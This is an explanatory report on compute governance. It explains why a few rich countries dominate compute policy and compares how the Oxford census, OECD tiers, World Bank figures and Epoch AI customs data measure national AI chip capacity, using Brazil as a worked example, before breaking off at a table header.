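# Equity in compute governance: why few countries make compute policy and how others can take part

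## What compute policy is and why the location of chips matters

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. Compute policy is any deliberate government action on compute, such as buying chips for universities or banning their sale to a rival country. The field is young. According to *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, no country then had data on its national AI compute capacity or a targeted plan for it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues noted in a footnote that action on compute came mostly from a handful of countries, concentrated in the richer part of the world. A government outside that group first needs to know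 what those countries control and what that control lets them do.

### The chips and the firms that supply them

Developers build modern AI models from data, algorithms and compute. The compute comes from AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A large model needs thousands of these chips, connected in a data centre.

Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model for users. When someone types a question into a chatbot, chips in a data centre run inference to answer it. A single training run takes far more compute than a single inference, but users ask so many questions that inference takes most of the total. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates of inference's share ranging from 60% at Google in 2019 to 2021 to 90% at Amazon's cloud arm. So a country that never trains a large model still depends on somebody's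 chips if its people use AI.

Chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. It is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100. The conversion uses the chips' stated specifications, and real performance can differ.

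Four steps lead from a chip on the drawing board to a working AI service: design, fabrication, deployment in data centres, and use.

Nvidia, an American company, leads in chip design. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share at over 90%, but they counted only data-centre GPUs, which excludes Google's TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Google's partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before.

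TSMC, in Taiwan, does about 90% of the world's advanced chipmaking, Epoch AI estimates. It depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are built only by ASML, in the Netherlands. This concentration may ease a little. Intel and Samsung both released chips of the newest generation in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), though those chips were for laptops and phones. Lately, the scarce inputs for AI chips have been high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. In 2025 the four largest designers, all American, took more than 90% of the world's supply of each, but only about 12% of the advanced processor dies, Epoch AI found, so extra processor factories alone would not have produced many more AI chips that year.

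Hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, own most of the finished chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, again all American companies, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All except Meta rent computing to outside customers, who choose which cloud region, a cluster of data centres in one area, to use.

No single company dominates the use of AI chips as TSMC dominates their fabrication. The best-known users are American developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They rent the vast majority of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its analysts also think that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to something other than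 frontier models, the most capable models of their day.

A chip that an American company designed and a Taiwanese company made may therefore belong to Amazon, serve a developer in San Francisco and be located in Sweden. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separates how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it. Where it is located is a further question, and much harder to answer from company accounts. Compute sovereignty means the degree to which a country controls the compute it depends on, and people who use the term may be referring to where the chips are, who owns them or who made them.

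### Access policy and control policy

Access policy increases the supply of compute or lowers its price. For example, through the AI Research Resource, the British government pays for AI chips and allots time on them to researchers, partly because university compute has fallen so far behind companies' compute. Compute that a government funds and allots in this way is called public compute.

Control policy restricts, monitors or sets conditions on compute. A mild example is Norway's requirement that data-centre operators register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, which Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins report in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. A severe example is the American export controls that keep the best AI chips out of China.

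Access policy takes money, but the chips don't have to be in the country, since a ministry can rent them abroad for its own universities. Control policy can be cheap, since a registration duty costs only a few civil servants' salaries, but it achieves nothing if the government has no data centres under its jurisdiction.

### Why chips are easier to govern than software

Some control policies regulate chips in order to govern AI itself. This approach is called compute governance, and Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, still make the fullest case for it. They first argue that compute matters enough to be worth governing. The compute used for notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, and developers kept paying for more because it improved their models fairly predictably. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier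 language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020.

They then argue that governments can get a grip on compute, for four reasons.

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because of their size and power use. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, which is now small, draws more than 25 megawatts. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, had the computing power of some 700,000 H100s, about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion. A data centre that large is hard to build in secret, although Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner might put one underground or inside another industrial plant. They also concede that satellite pictures do not reveal what the machines are computing. To find out, a regulator needs the operator to report it, which raises questions of privacy.

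Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. While one user occupies a chip, another cannot. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone who has a copy can make more. In the 1970s, for example, the United States tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. The same difficulty arises after training with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Running a single copy needs little compute, so control over large data centres does much less to govern how people use these models.

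Compute can be measured, because officials can count chips and each chip has a rated speed and memory. Skill is very hard to count. But compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. A compute threshold that identified the dangerous models one year may cover rather ordinary ones a few years later.

The last reason is that several steps of the supply chain have so few suppliers that rules for a handful of companies reach most of the world's AI chips. Any state with a large data centre on its soil can detect it, count its chips and order it to deny someone access, but only the few governments with authority over firms like Nvidia, TSMC or ASML can make use of this concentration of suppliers. Everyone else has reason to worry about it. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the risks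 of their own proposal.

### Compute thresholds

Because compute can be measured, lawmakers can set a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies.

The main compute threshold now in force is in the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic on numbers in a standard computer format. The total is cumulative and includes synthetic data generation and later fine-tuning as well as the main training run, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, which describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities.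 The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to this class because of its capabilities or impact, and it must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training. At 40% of that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold in 10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about a month. A site the size of New Carlisle would need around ten hours if all of it could work on one model. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the threshold.

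Thresholds can also apply to hardware. An American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one threshold for models, at 10^26 operations, and another for clusters of chips, at 10^20 operations a second.

### Three holds a state can have over AI

A number in a statute has no effect unless the state can enforce it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues, at Oxford and the Australian National University, distinguish three bases for this power.

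A government can have authority over the developer, as the United States does over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which answer to American law wherever their customers live. It can also have authority over a market that the developer wants. The European Union is the standard example. Its compute threshold counts operations performed on chips anywhere in the world, and an American developer complies because it would otherwise lose European customers. Finally, a government can have authority over the place where the chips are located.

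A small state without large AI firms lacks the first of these, and nearly always lacks market power as well. It can forbid its own hospitals or banks to use a model, but a developer with a billion users is unlikely to redesign the model to win them back. Every state does have territory, however, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues call territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind. A government with AI chips on its soil could require an audit of a model and its data before training begins in a local data centre, keep records of who trains what, or refuse to let a system run there. It could do this without a treaty or a technology company of its own.

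Compute policy has no force in a country without AI chips. If such a country passes a law on data centre audits, the law binds nobody. Machines in another state process its citizens' AI queries under that state's rules. The country could claim the right to regulate those machines, but the claim would be hard to enforce and the other state would probably object. Most countries are in roughly this position with respect to the large cloud providers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of six of these providers in October 2023 and found that the vast majority of countries had no cloud region.

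Hosting chips may still give a country less power than the argument suggests. The experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed said that developers could usually send training work to American cloud regions with little loss of performance, so a small host that sets strict terms for training may lose the work. Inference is somewhat harder to move, because a voice assistant responds badly if the server is too far from the speaker and moving data costs money. A host therefore has more say over running models for people nearby than over training them. The chip owner's home government also has a claim. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American law enforcement can demand data that an American company holds in a data centre anywhere. A country that hosts a hyperscaler's data centre shares authority over it with the American or Chinese government, which is in the stronger position.

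So a small state could in principle use only one of the three sources of control, which is having the chips on its territory, and that gives it only partial control. Whether this is worth the price of a data centre depends on what else the country would get from the chips.

### "Global North" and "Global South"

Writers on this subject divide countries into a Global North, the richer industrialised countries, and a Global South, the developing ones. The terms are useful shorthand for a real difference in wealth, though they have little to do with latitude (Australia counts as North). But several of the countries that matter most for compute fit neither group well. China negotiates at the United Nations alongside the developing countries but is one of the two largest AI powers. Singapore and the Gulf states belong to the same developing-country bloc but are rich enough to buy chips in quantity.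 India is poor per head, but it was the only Southern country besides China where the Oxford census found chips suited to training.

The labels "North" and "South" are imprecise, even in the census itself. For their grouping to work, Lehdonvirta and colleagues have to count Singapore in the North and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, in the South.

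## Measuring how much AI compute a country has

Nobody keeps a public register of the world's AI chips. According to the World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, companies treat the details of their infrastructure as trade secrets, and governments may withhold data for national security reasons. Researchers therefore estimate a country's compute from available data, such as cloud companies' catalogues, supercomputer rankings and customs records. These estimates differ a lot depending on what they count, so an adviser who quotes one should know what was counted. For example, China has had more cloud regions with GPUs than the United States, yet it has only 2% of the world's listed supercomputing capacity.

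### The Oxford census and its three categories

The Oxford census of October 2023 was the first attempt to map where customers can rent AI chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues used the websites and customer interfaces of six cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) to list every cloud region and note which of five Nvidia chips it offered. They found three of the chips on offer, the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100, which was then the most powerful. No region offered the other two, which were versions Nvidia had made for China to get round American export rules.

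The team found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries had GPUs. China had 27 of the GPU regions and the United States had 22, for a total of 49, compared with 52 in the rest of the world.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted countries by the best chip available there. The "Compute North" has A100s or H100s, which suit training, and consists of 17 countries: the United States, China and 15 others. The "Compute South" consists of 13 countries with only V100s, which are slow for training but adequate for inference. The remaining countries, where none of the six companies had a region with GPUs, are the "Compute Desert".

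The paper places all lower-middle-income and low-income countries in the Desert, but its own table contradicts this. India is a lower-middle-income country in the World Bank's grouping, and the table gives it nine cloud regions, three of them with GPUs and one with A100s. India therefore belongs to the Compute North, where the authors themselves put it a few paragraphs earlier. The claim holds for the other countries in these income groups, but India has about 18% of the world's people. (There is a smaller slip on Latin America. The text gives it five regions with GPUs, while the entries for Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru add up to six.)

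The label "Desert" can also mislead, because the census covered only chips that the six companies rent to the public. Finland falls in the Desert because its one cloud region had no GPUs, but the LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani has 11,912 GPUs made by AMD, a competitor of Nvidia. The census left out government machines like LUMI, clusters that firms such as Meta build for themselves, and Google's TPUs.

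Its largest gap is that it doesn't count chips, so a region with fifty A100s scores the same as one with fifty thousand. The experts the team interviewed generally agreed that American regions had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere, but none would or could give numbers.

The results are also old. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, updated in November 2026, reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a country that buys nothing loses about 60% of its share every year. A country can also move from South to North in the census just as fast, if a single company offers one better chip there.

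### The OECD's four tiers

In 2025 the OECD published a successor to the census, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, which Lehdonvirta helped to write. It still counted cloud regions and sorted economies by what those regions offered. The OECD has since automated the work with a program that queries each cloud company's public interface for the machines a customer can rent at each location.

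The unit is now the availability zone, the smallest location that a cloud company's interface lets a customer choose. A cloud region contains one or more zones, and a zone may contain several data centres. The OECD puts each chip in one of four tiers:

| Tier | What the chip can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia A100, H100 and B300; newer Google TPUs |
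| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia V100, A10 and L4 |
| 3 | Inference only | Nvidia T4; Amazon Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI work | Nvidia Tesla P4 and P100 |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, for example on texts in a local language. Each zone takes the tier of its best chip, and zones without GPUs form a separate class.

The tiers are more informative than the Oxford categories. They cover Google's and Amazon's own chips, and they class the V100 as suitable for fine-tuning, which is probably the kind of training a country with little compute most wants to do. But Tier 1 is so broad that it groups the A100, from 2020, with the B300, which is several times as fast. One Google chip, the TPU v3, appears in both Tier 1 and Tier 2. The OECD acknowledges that the method still shows only whether a chip is available, not how many there are.

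The two counts are also risky to compare because they cover different companies. The OECD's program covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Exoscale, a smaller European provider. Huawei, which was in the Oxford census, will be added in a later update, as will Oracle and CoreWeave. If Huawei owned a country's only region with GPUs, that country would seem to have lost them since 2023, even if they were all still there.

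The OECD's main indicator can also be misread. It divides the number of a country's zones in a given tier by all its zones, so it describes the mix of zones within a country, not how many the country has. The same kind of ratio applied to the Oxford data would give Peru 100%, because its only cloud region had GPUs. The United States would score 81% and Brazil 20%. The percentage is best read alongside the number of zones.

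The OECD regularly updates the country results on its OECD.AI website, so officials should use the live entry, with its date, and treat any printed table as out of date. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites an analysis by University of Oxford researchers that found only 32 countries worldwide host data centres with the compute for advanced AI development. That is close to the 30 countries with GPUs in 2023, though the two counts may be based on different definitions of a host country.

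### The World Bank's figures by income group

The World Bank used older kinds of data that cover many more countries. Its supercomputer figures come from the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest machines. It also looked at secure internet servers, which host encrypted websites. Finally, it measured the capacity, in megawatts, of co-location data centres, whose owners rent out space and power for other firms' machines. The supercomputer and data-centre figures are for June 2025.

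| Share of the world total | High-income countries | United States (also in the previous column) | China | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 supercomputers | 86% | 35% | 9% | 0% |
| TOP500 computing capacity | 97% | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| Secure internet servers | 91% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Co-location capacity | 77% | nearly 40% | 7% | 1% |
| Population | about 18% | 4% | 17% | 16% |

Developing countries' share of compute looks largest when measured by co-location capacity. Upper-middle-income countries, including China, have 18% of this capacity, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%. But co-location capacity may be used for bank records or video streaming rather than AI chips. The measure also leaves out cloud companies' own data centres, which hold much of the world's AI compute.

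The supercomputer figures allow a rough estimate of the gap in capacity per person. The United States has about 50% of capacity and 4% of the world's people, so its share of capacity is 12.5 times its share of population. According to the World Bank, middle-income countries other than China and India have 1% of capacity and 48% of population, a ratio of about 0.021. The United States therefore has about 600 times as much capacity per person as these countries.

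But the 48% is probably a mistake. According to another figure in the chapter, low- and middle-income countries excluding China have 65% of the world's people. Subtracting India's 18% leaves 47%, but that still includes the 9% who live in low-income countries. Without them, the middle-income share would be about 38% and the gap about 475 to 1. The capacity share is also rounded, so "1%" could mean 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the gap between about 320 and 950 to 1. The safest estimate is several hundred to one.

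Part of this gap reflects income. The United States produces 27% of the world's output, and the same middle-income countries produce 15%. Income differences account for a factor of about 17, but the American lead in supercomputing relative to output is still about 28 to 1, which needs some other explanation.

These sums all describe supercomputers, which are an imperfect proxy for AI compute. Most scientific supercomputers were not designed for AI training, and the TOP500 ranks machines by their speed at high-precision arithmetic, which AI training mostly doesn't need. Owners also choose whether to enter their machines. A 2023 OECD analysis, cited by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, gave China 32% of the listed systems, and two years later it had 9%. Chinese operators more likely stopped entering their supercomputers than scrapped that many, and the World Bank says its own figure for China, 2%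 of capacity, is probably an underestimate.

Countries rank differently when researchers compare the GPU clusters that companies use for AI. In May 2025, according to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which are strong in traditional supercomputing, had only marginal shares, although Germany alone hosts 41 of the TOP500 machines. A high place in the TOP500 is therefore weak evidence that a country's AI developers have chips to use.

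A country with few machines might still rent plenty of compute abroad, and none of these measures would show it. The World Bank's trade data suggest that poor countries do not rent much. The United States supplies about 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. In 2023, high-income countries bought 84% of American cloud exports, upper-middle-income countries 14%, lower-middle-income countries 2%, and low-income countries almost nothing. However, trade statistics probably miss most foreign sales, since recorded American exports came to $8.3 billion, only 4% of the revenue of the three big cloud companies. Local subsidiaries may make the missing sales.

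### Epoch AI's estimate from customs records

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page summarises a newer method that Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced in October 2026. Almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records track their shipments. Melito and Juniewicz combined these records with data on the chips that China makes for itself. They estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何's (2026) Taiwanese news report on the release, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

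That leaves about 18% for all other countries, which have roughly 79% of the world's people. Per person, the United States has received about 80 times as much AI compute as this group. The group includes Japan, Western Europe and the Gulf states, so the gap with Africa or Latin America must be wider.

Published splits of the remainder are crude and come from the older data on GPU clusters. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, charts figures from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve that give the United States 75%, China 15%, the European Union under 5% and the rest of the world 5%. That last 5% includes every African and Latin American country. The customs estimate leaves nearly twice as much for countries other than the United States and China, and it is probably the better guide because Epoch AI's cluster dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity in March 2025,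 according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A dataset of large known clusters also easily misses chips in smaller installations, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the dataset's Chinese figures as lower bounds.

The main problem with customs records is smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total compute. If a trader declares chips for one country and secretly sends them on to another, analysts will overestimate the first country's share unless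 they correct for this. For a small country on a transit route, the error could be larger than its actual compute.

Even a perfect record of where chips are would not show who uses them. American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in data centres outside China, and Epoch AI leaves this rented compute out of its smuggling estimate. Similarly, if a Kenyan start-up rents chips in Ireland, that compute appears under Ireland in the Oxford census, the OECD's tiers and the customs data.

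### Why China led on one measure and trails on the others

China has more regions with GPUs than the United States (27 against 22), but only 10% of the world's AI compute against America's 72%. Differences in the chips explain part of this gap. In the Oxford census, 18 American regions offered A100s and eight offered H100s, while nine Chinese regions offered A100s and none offered H100s. The customs estimate also suggests that China's chips are weaker. According to 何, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power, because it relies on weaker models and because of export controls. The average chip in China therefore has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

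The size of the sites matters at least as much. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which was the world's largest AI data centre when Epoch AI compared the two in November 2026. A count of sites would treat them as equal. Much American compute is also in private clusters that are not rented to the public, so the Oxford census excluded it.

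H100-equivalents solve most of these problems, but they measure capacity for training better than capacity for inference, because inference speed also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents may therefore understate how far behind a country that relies on old chips is in running agents.

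### Placing Brazil on each measure

Brazilian officials could use the Oxford census as a baseline for 2023. Brazil had five cloud regions, as many as Germany or Italy, but only one had GPUs, and those were V100s. That put Brazil in the Compute South with South Africa, which had V100s in one of its three regions.

Next, the official should look up Brazil on OECD.AI and write down how many availability zones it has in each tier. If V100s are still the best chips on offer, Brazil's best zones are in Tier 2. If a cloud company has since added a Tier 1 chip, the official should ask the company how many a customer can get, because a zone may be labelled Tier 1 even if it has only a handful of these chips.

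Brazil looks much stronger in the World Bank's data. It hosts nine of the TOP500 supercomputers, more than any other middle-income country except China. (The United States has 175, or about twelve times as many per person.) The World Bank also lists it among the developing countries with a decent number of servers and co-location data centres. Brazil and Mexico together buy a third of American cloud exports to developing countries. The official can tell little about Brazil's AI compute from the nine supercomputers without finding out what chips they contain and who can get time on them.

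The headline customs estimate does not list Brazil separately but includes it in the 18% that went to neither the United States nor China. Epoch AI's database of chip imports is the place to look for a national figure, but a government can get a better one by checking its own customs records and asking importers what they bought.

Suppose Brazil's officials found 5,000 H100s and 10,000 A100s (the numbers are invented). An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's rated speed, so the total would be about 8,200 H100-equivalents. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports, citing Epoch AI, that some 60 very large data centres had the computing power of about 12 million H100s in July 2026, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents, of which Brazil would have about 0.02%. Brazil has about 2.6% of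 the world's people, so a share proportional to its population would be over a million H100-equivalents, some 140 times the invented stock.

An official who wants to see who is behind the hardware can use *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), which profiles Brazil, Chile, Peru, South Africa and some forty other countries and territories. The report separates what firms headquartered in a country do from what takes place on its soil. For example, Vietnamese firms hold one position in the AI supply chain, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link proves that the government has control.

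The right figure for the official's brief depends on the decision. A proposal to audit models in local data centres needs the OECD's tiers and the companies' own chip numbers, because the audit can cover only machines in Brazil. The customs estimate is the best available figure for an argument about how compute is distributed across the world. If universities complain that they cannot get chips, none of these measures can confirm this, and the ministry will have to ask them how many GPU-hours they requested last year and how many they got.

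## Checking which governments make compute policy

Sastry and colleagues observed in passing in 2024 that compute policy came mostly from a handful of richer countries, without counting the policies. Several groups have since counted AI strategies, public AI projects, state-backed supercomputers and AI rules. None counted compute policies themselves, so an adviser who wants to test the claim has to work out what each figure implies about compute.

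Which governments make compute policy depends on how much a government must do to count. Some might only mention compute in a national AI strategy. Others might fund access to chips for researchers or firms, set rules for data centres or large training runs, control exports of chips and chipmaking machines, or help write international rules. Many countries have a national AI strategy, but few have export controls on AI hardware.

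### Mentions in national strategies

Poorer countries are adopting AI strategies quickly. More than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026). Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica recently adopted strategies, while Mexico and South Africa were still preparing theirs. Gabon's government had reviewed its draft by late November 2026, according to *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026).

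A country can have a national AI strategy without having a compute policy. According to the OECD's *AI compute* page, many national strategies do not address domestic compute capacity. Canada's strategy, launched in June 2026 and listed in the OECD's Policy Navigator, does cover it, with sovereign AI infrastructure and research capabilities as one of its six pillars. Stanford HAI warns that its data show what governments have published and should be taken as intent, since nobody checked how much they carried out.

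Liu and Turobov, at Cambridge's Bennett School, checked 117 policy and regulatory documents against a list of 137 elements of the AI supply chain, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity. The documents came from the EU, the OECD and most of the 47 countries and territories that Liu and Turobov profile. Roughly a third of all mentions concerned four elements: public subsidy and state investment, standards and governance venues, hosting jurisdiction and data governance, and specialised or national datasets. A third of the 137 elements did not come up.

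None of the four items named most often is hardware. Governments tend to name the finished product, such as a large language model, or the capital to pay for it, and to overlook the materials, chip design, packaging and networking equipment it depends on. Because packaging is in short supply, a ministry that plans only for the money may wait a long time for its machines after its budget is ready.

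The United States, China and the EU name elements in more parts of the supply chain than other governments do. Qatar's documents emphasise data, Japan's emphasise equipment, and Malaysia's the expansion of chip fabrication. In Africa, the study profiles only Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa.

Its coding scheme can help an adviser check a draft strategy. Liu and Turobov sort each policy by whether it funds, facilitates, restricts, requires, monitors or merely aspires. Access policy covers funding and facilitating, which means easing conditions, for example with faster permits or priority for a grid connection. Control policy covers restricting, requiring and monitoring. A policy that merely aspires states a goal without any instrument for reaching it. If every sentence about compute in a strategy is of this last kind, the country does not yet have a compute policy.

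### Governments that pay for compute

Vanderbilt University's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) selects nine governments that were building or planning public AI infrastructure: Britain, Canada, the EU, Japan, the United States, China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Even this short list includes governments outside the Global North.

The fullest count is in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The August 2026 update lists 185 government-backed projects. About 59% involve infrastructure, such as data centres, GPU clusters and schemes that give people computing time. Another 32% involve models and 9% involve data.

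These figures depend a good deal on what counts as a project. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), the methodology for the first edition, requires material government support, an explicit aim of treating domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset, and a substantial investment in infrastructure, models or data. Where the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. CNAS deliberately set these minimums low to avoid mistaking a small budget for a lack of ambition. A press release about a "strategic partnership" with a chip company qualifies only if it comes with a formal agreement and a real contribution.

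CNAS leaves out the United States and China, so all its shares describe the rest of the world. Its count also favours governments that build compute. It excludes those that only regulate, and because the compute must be in the country or its region, it excludes a ministry's renting of chips abroad for its universities, although that is access policy too.

Even so, the number of governments with projects has grown quickly. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), 16 governments had projects in 2023, most of them rich ones in Europe, East Asia and the Gulf. By mid-2026, 67 countries and the European Union had them. These countries make up about a third of the world's total and produce 90% of economic output outside the United States and China. The ten newest are Egypt and Ghana in Africa, five countries in Asia and the Pacific (Pakistan, Nepal, Cambodia,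 the Philippines and Papua New Guinea), and Uruguay, Paraguay and the Dominican Republic in Latin America and the Caribbean. CNAS describes all ten as lower- and middle-income economies, though the World Bank classes Uruguay as high-income.

Part of the recent growth must come from better searching. The first edition, in April 2026, had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026), by one of the index's compilers. CNAS found only 41 new projects in the first half of 2026, too few to explain the rise from 139 to 185, so at least a few of the additions are older projects that the team had missed. It has probably missed others, since CNAS concedes that it may overlook projects without documents in English or an easily translated language.

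Forty percent of the 67 countries back only one project, and for some that project is a language model or a dataset and involves no chips. India has the most projects, with 11, and added four infrastructure programmes in the first half of 2026. Only a few places, such as India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan, are running programmes for compute, models and data at the same time.

Investment is far more concentrated than projects. Ten countries have nearly 40% of the projects, but the ten largest spenders account for about 90% of disclosed investment. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the total. Countries outside the top ten rarely spend more than a few hundred million dollars each.

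These spending shares are much less reliable than the project counts, because CNAS adds together announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, and its sources don't consistently separate them. Some governments also publish no figure. Poland's Helios supercomputer, with 464 Nvidia chips, has no budget in the index, and neither does the language model that a South Korean consortium trained on up to 1,536 GPUs.

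The largest sums need particular care. For example, the index gives Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or nearly $900,000 per chip. Amazon's site at New Carlisle cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and power, and a Blackwell chip has only two or three times the computing power of an H100. The $3.54 billion also equals the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi announced for its whole government digital strategy for 2025 to 2027. Most of the money probably pays for things other than AI compute.

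Stanford HAI avoids the problem of promised money by counting machines, using Epoch AI's data on large GPU clusters and leaving out planned systems. In Europe and Central Asia, clusters with full or partial state ownership rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, largely through the EU's joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC. North America reached 41, nearly seven times its 2018 figure, and East Asia and the Pacific without China reached 27, about four times. China had 85, as many as Europe, Central Asia and North America together. Latin America and the Caribbean had 8, the Middle East and North Africa 3, and South Asia 2, while sub-Saharan Africa is missing from the chart. (The summary at the head of the chapter muddles the last three regions. These are the figures in the chart and the main text.)

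The Middle East and East Asia together have over 80% of the investment in the CNAS index, yet Epoch AI's data show only three state-backed clusters in the Middle East and North Africa. Either much of the Gulf's money has not yet been used to install machines, or it went into a few very large sites, each of which counts the same as a small one. Epoch AI's data also cover only a fraction of the world's capacity.

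A government can increase the supply of compute without buying any. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, recommends that countries struggling to attract data centres first address permit backlogs, queues for grid connections, transmission bottlenecks and equipment shortages. It advises against spending scarce public money on energy subsidies or tax cuts for a lucrative industry. Such reforms are access policy, but they barely show up in counts of projects or spending.

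### Rules on data centres and large training runs

Very few places have legal duties that depend on an amount of compute. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. South Korea's framework act on AI, in force since January 2026, puts safety duties on systems above a level of training compute that the government sets by decree. The American federal threshold ended when the 2023 executive order was revoked, but California's SB 53, from September 2025, requires large developers to disclose safety protocols and report incidents if they train models with more than 10^26 operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes that figure as a common trigger for extra scrutiny and groups the possible duties on AI companies into four kinds: notifying the government before a very large training run, informing it about physical and digital security, reporting large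 data centres and large cloud jobs for foreign customers, and sharing the results of safety tests.

Norway's register of data centres is a similar but lighter rule. China regulates AI closely, but its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public, regardless of the compute behind them. Counting by country can mislead, because a single legislature wrote the EU's threshold, which applies in 27 member states.

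The closest thing to a worldwide count of rules covers AI policy in general. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, catalogues 734 instruments from 2011 to 2024 that aim to make AI safer or better aligned with human values. The table shows its regional totals alongside Stanford HAI's figures for data localisation measures, which require data to stay within a country or limit its transfer abroad.

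| Region | AI policy instruments, 2011–2024 | Share of instruments | Data localisation measures by 2024 |
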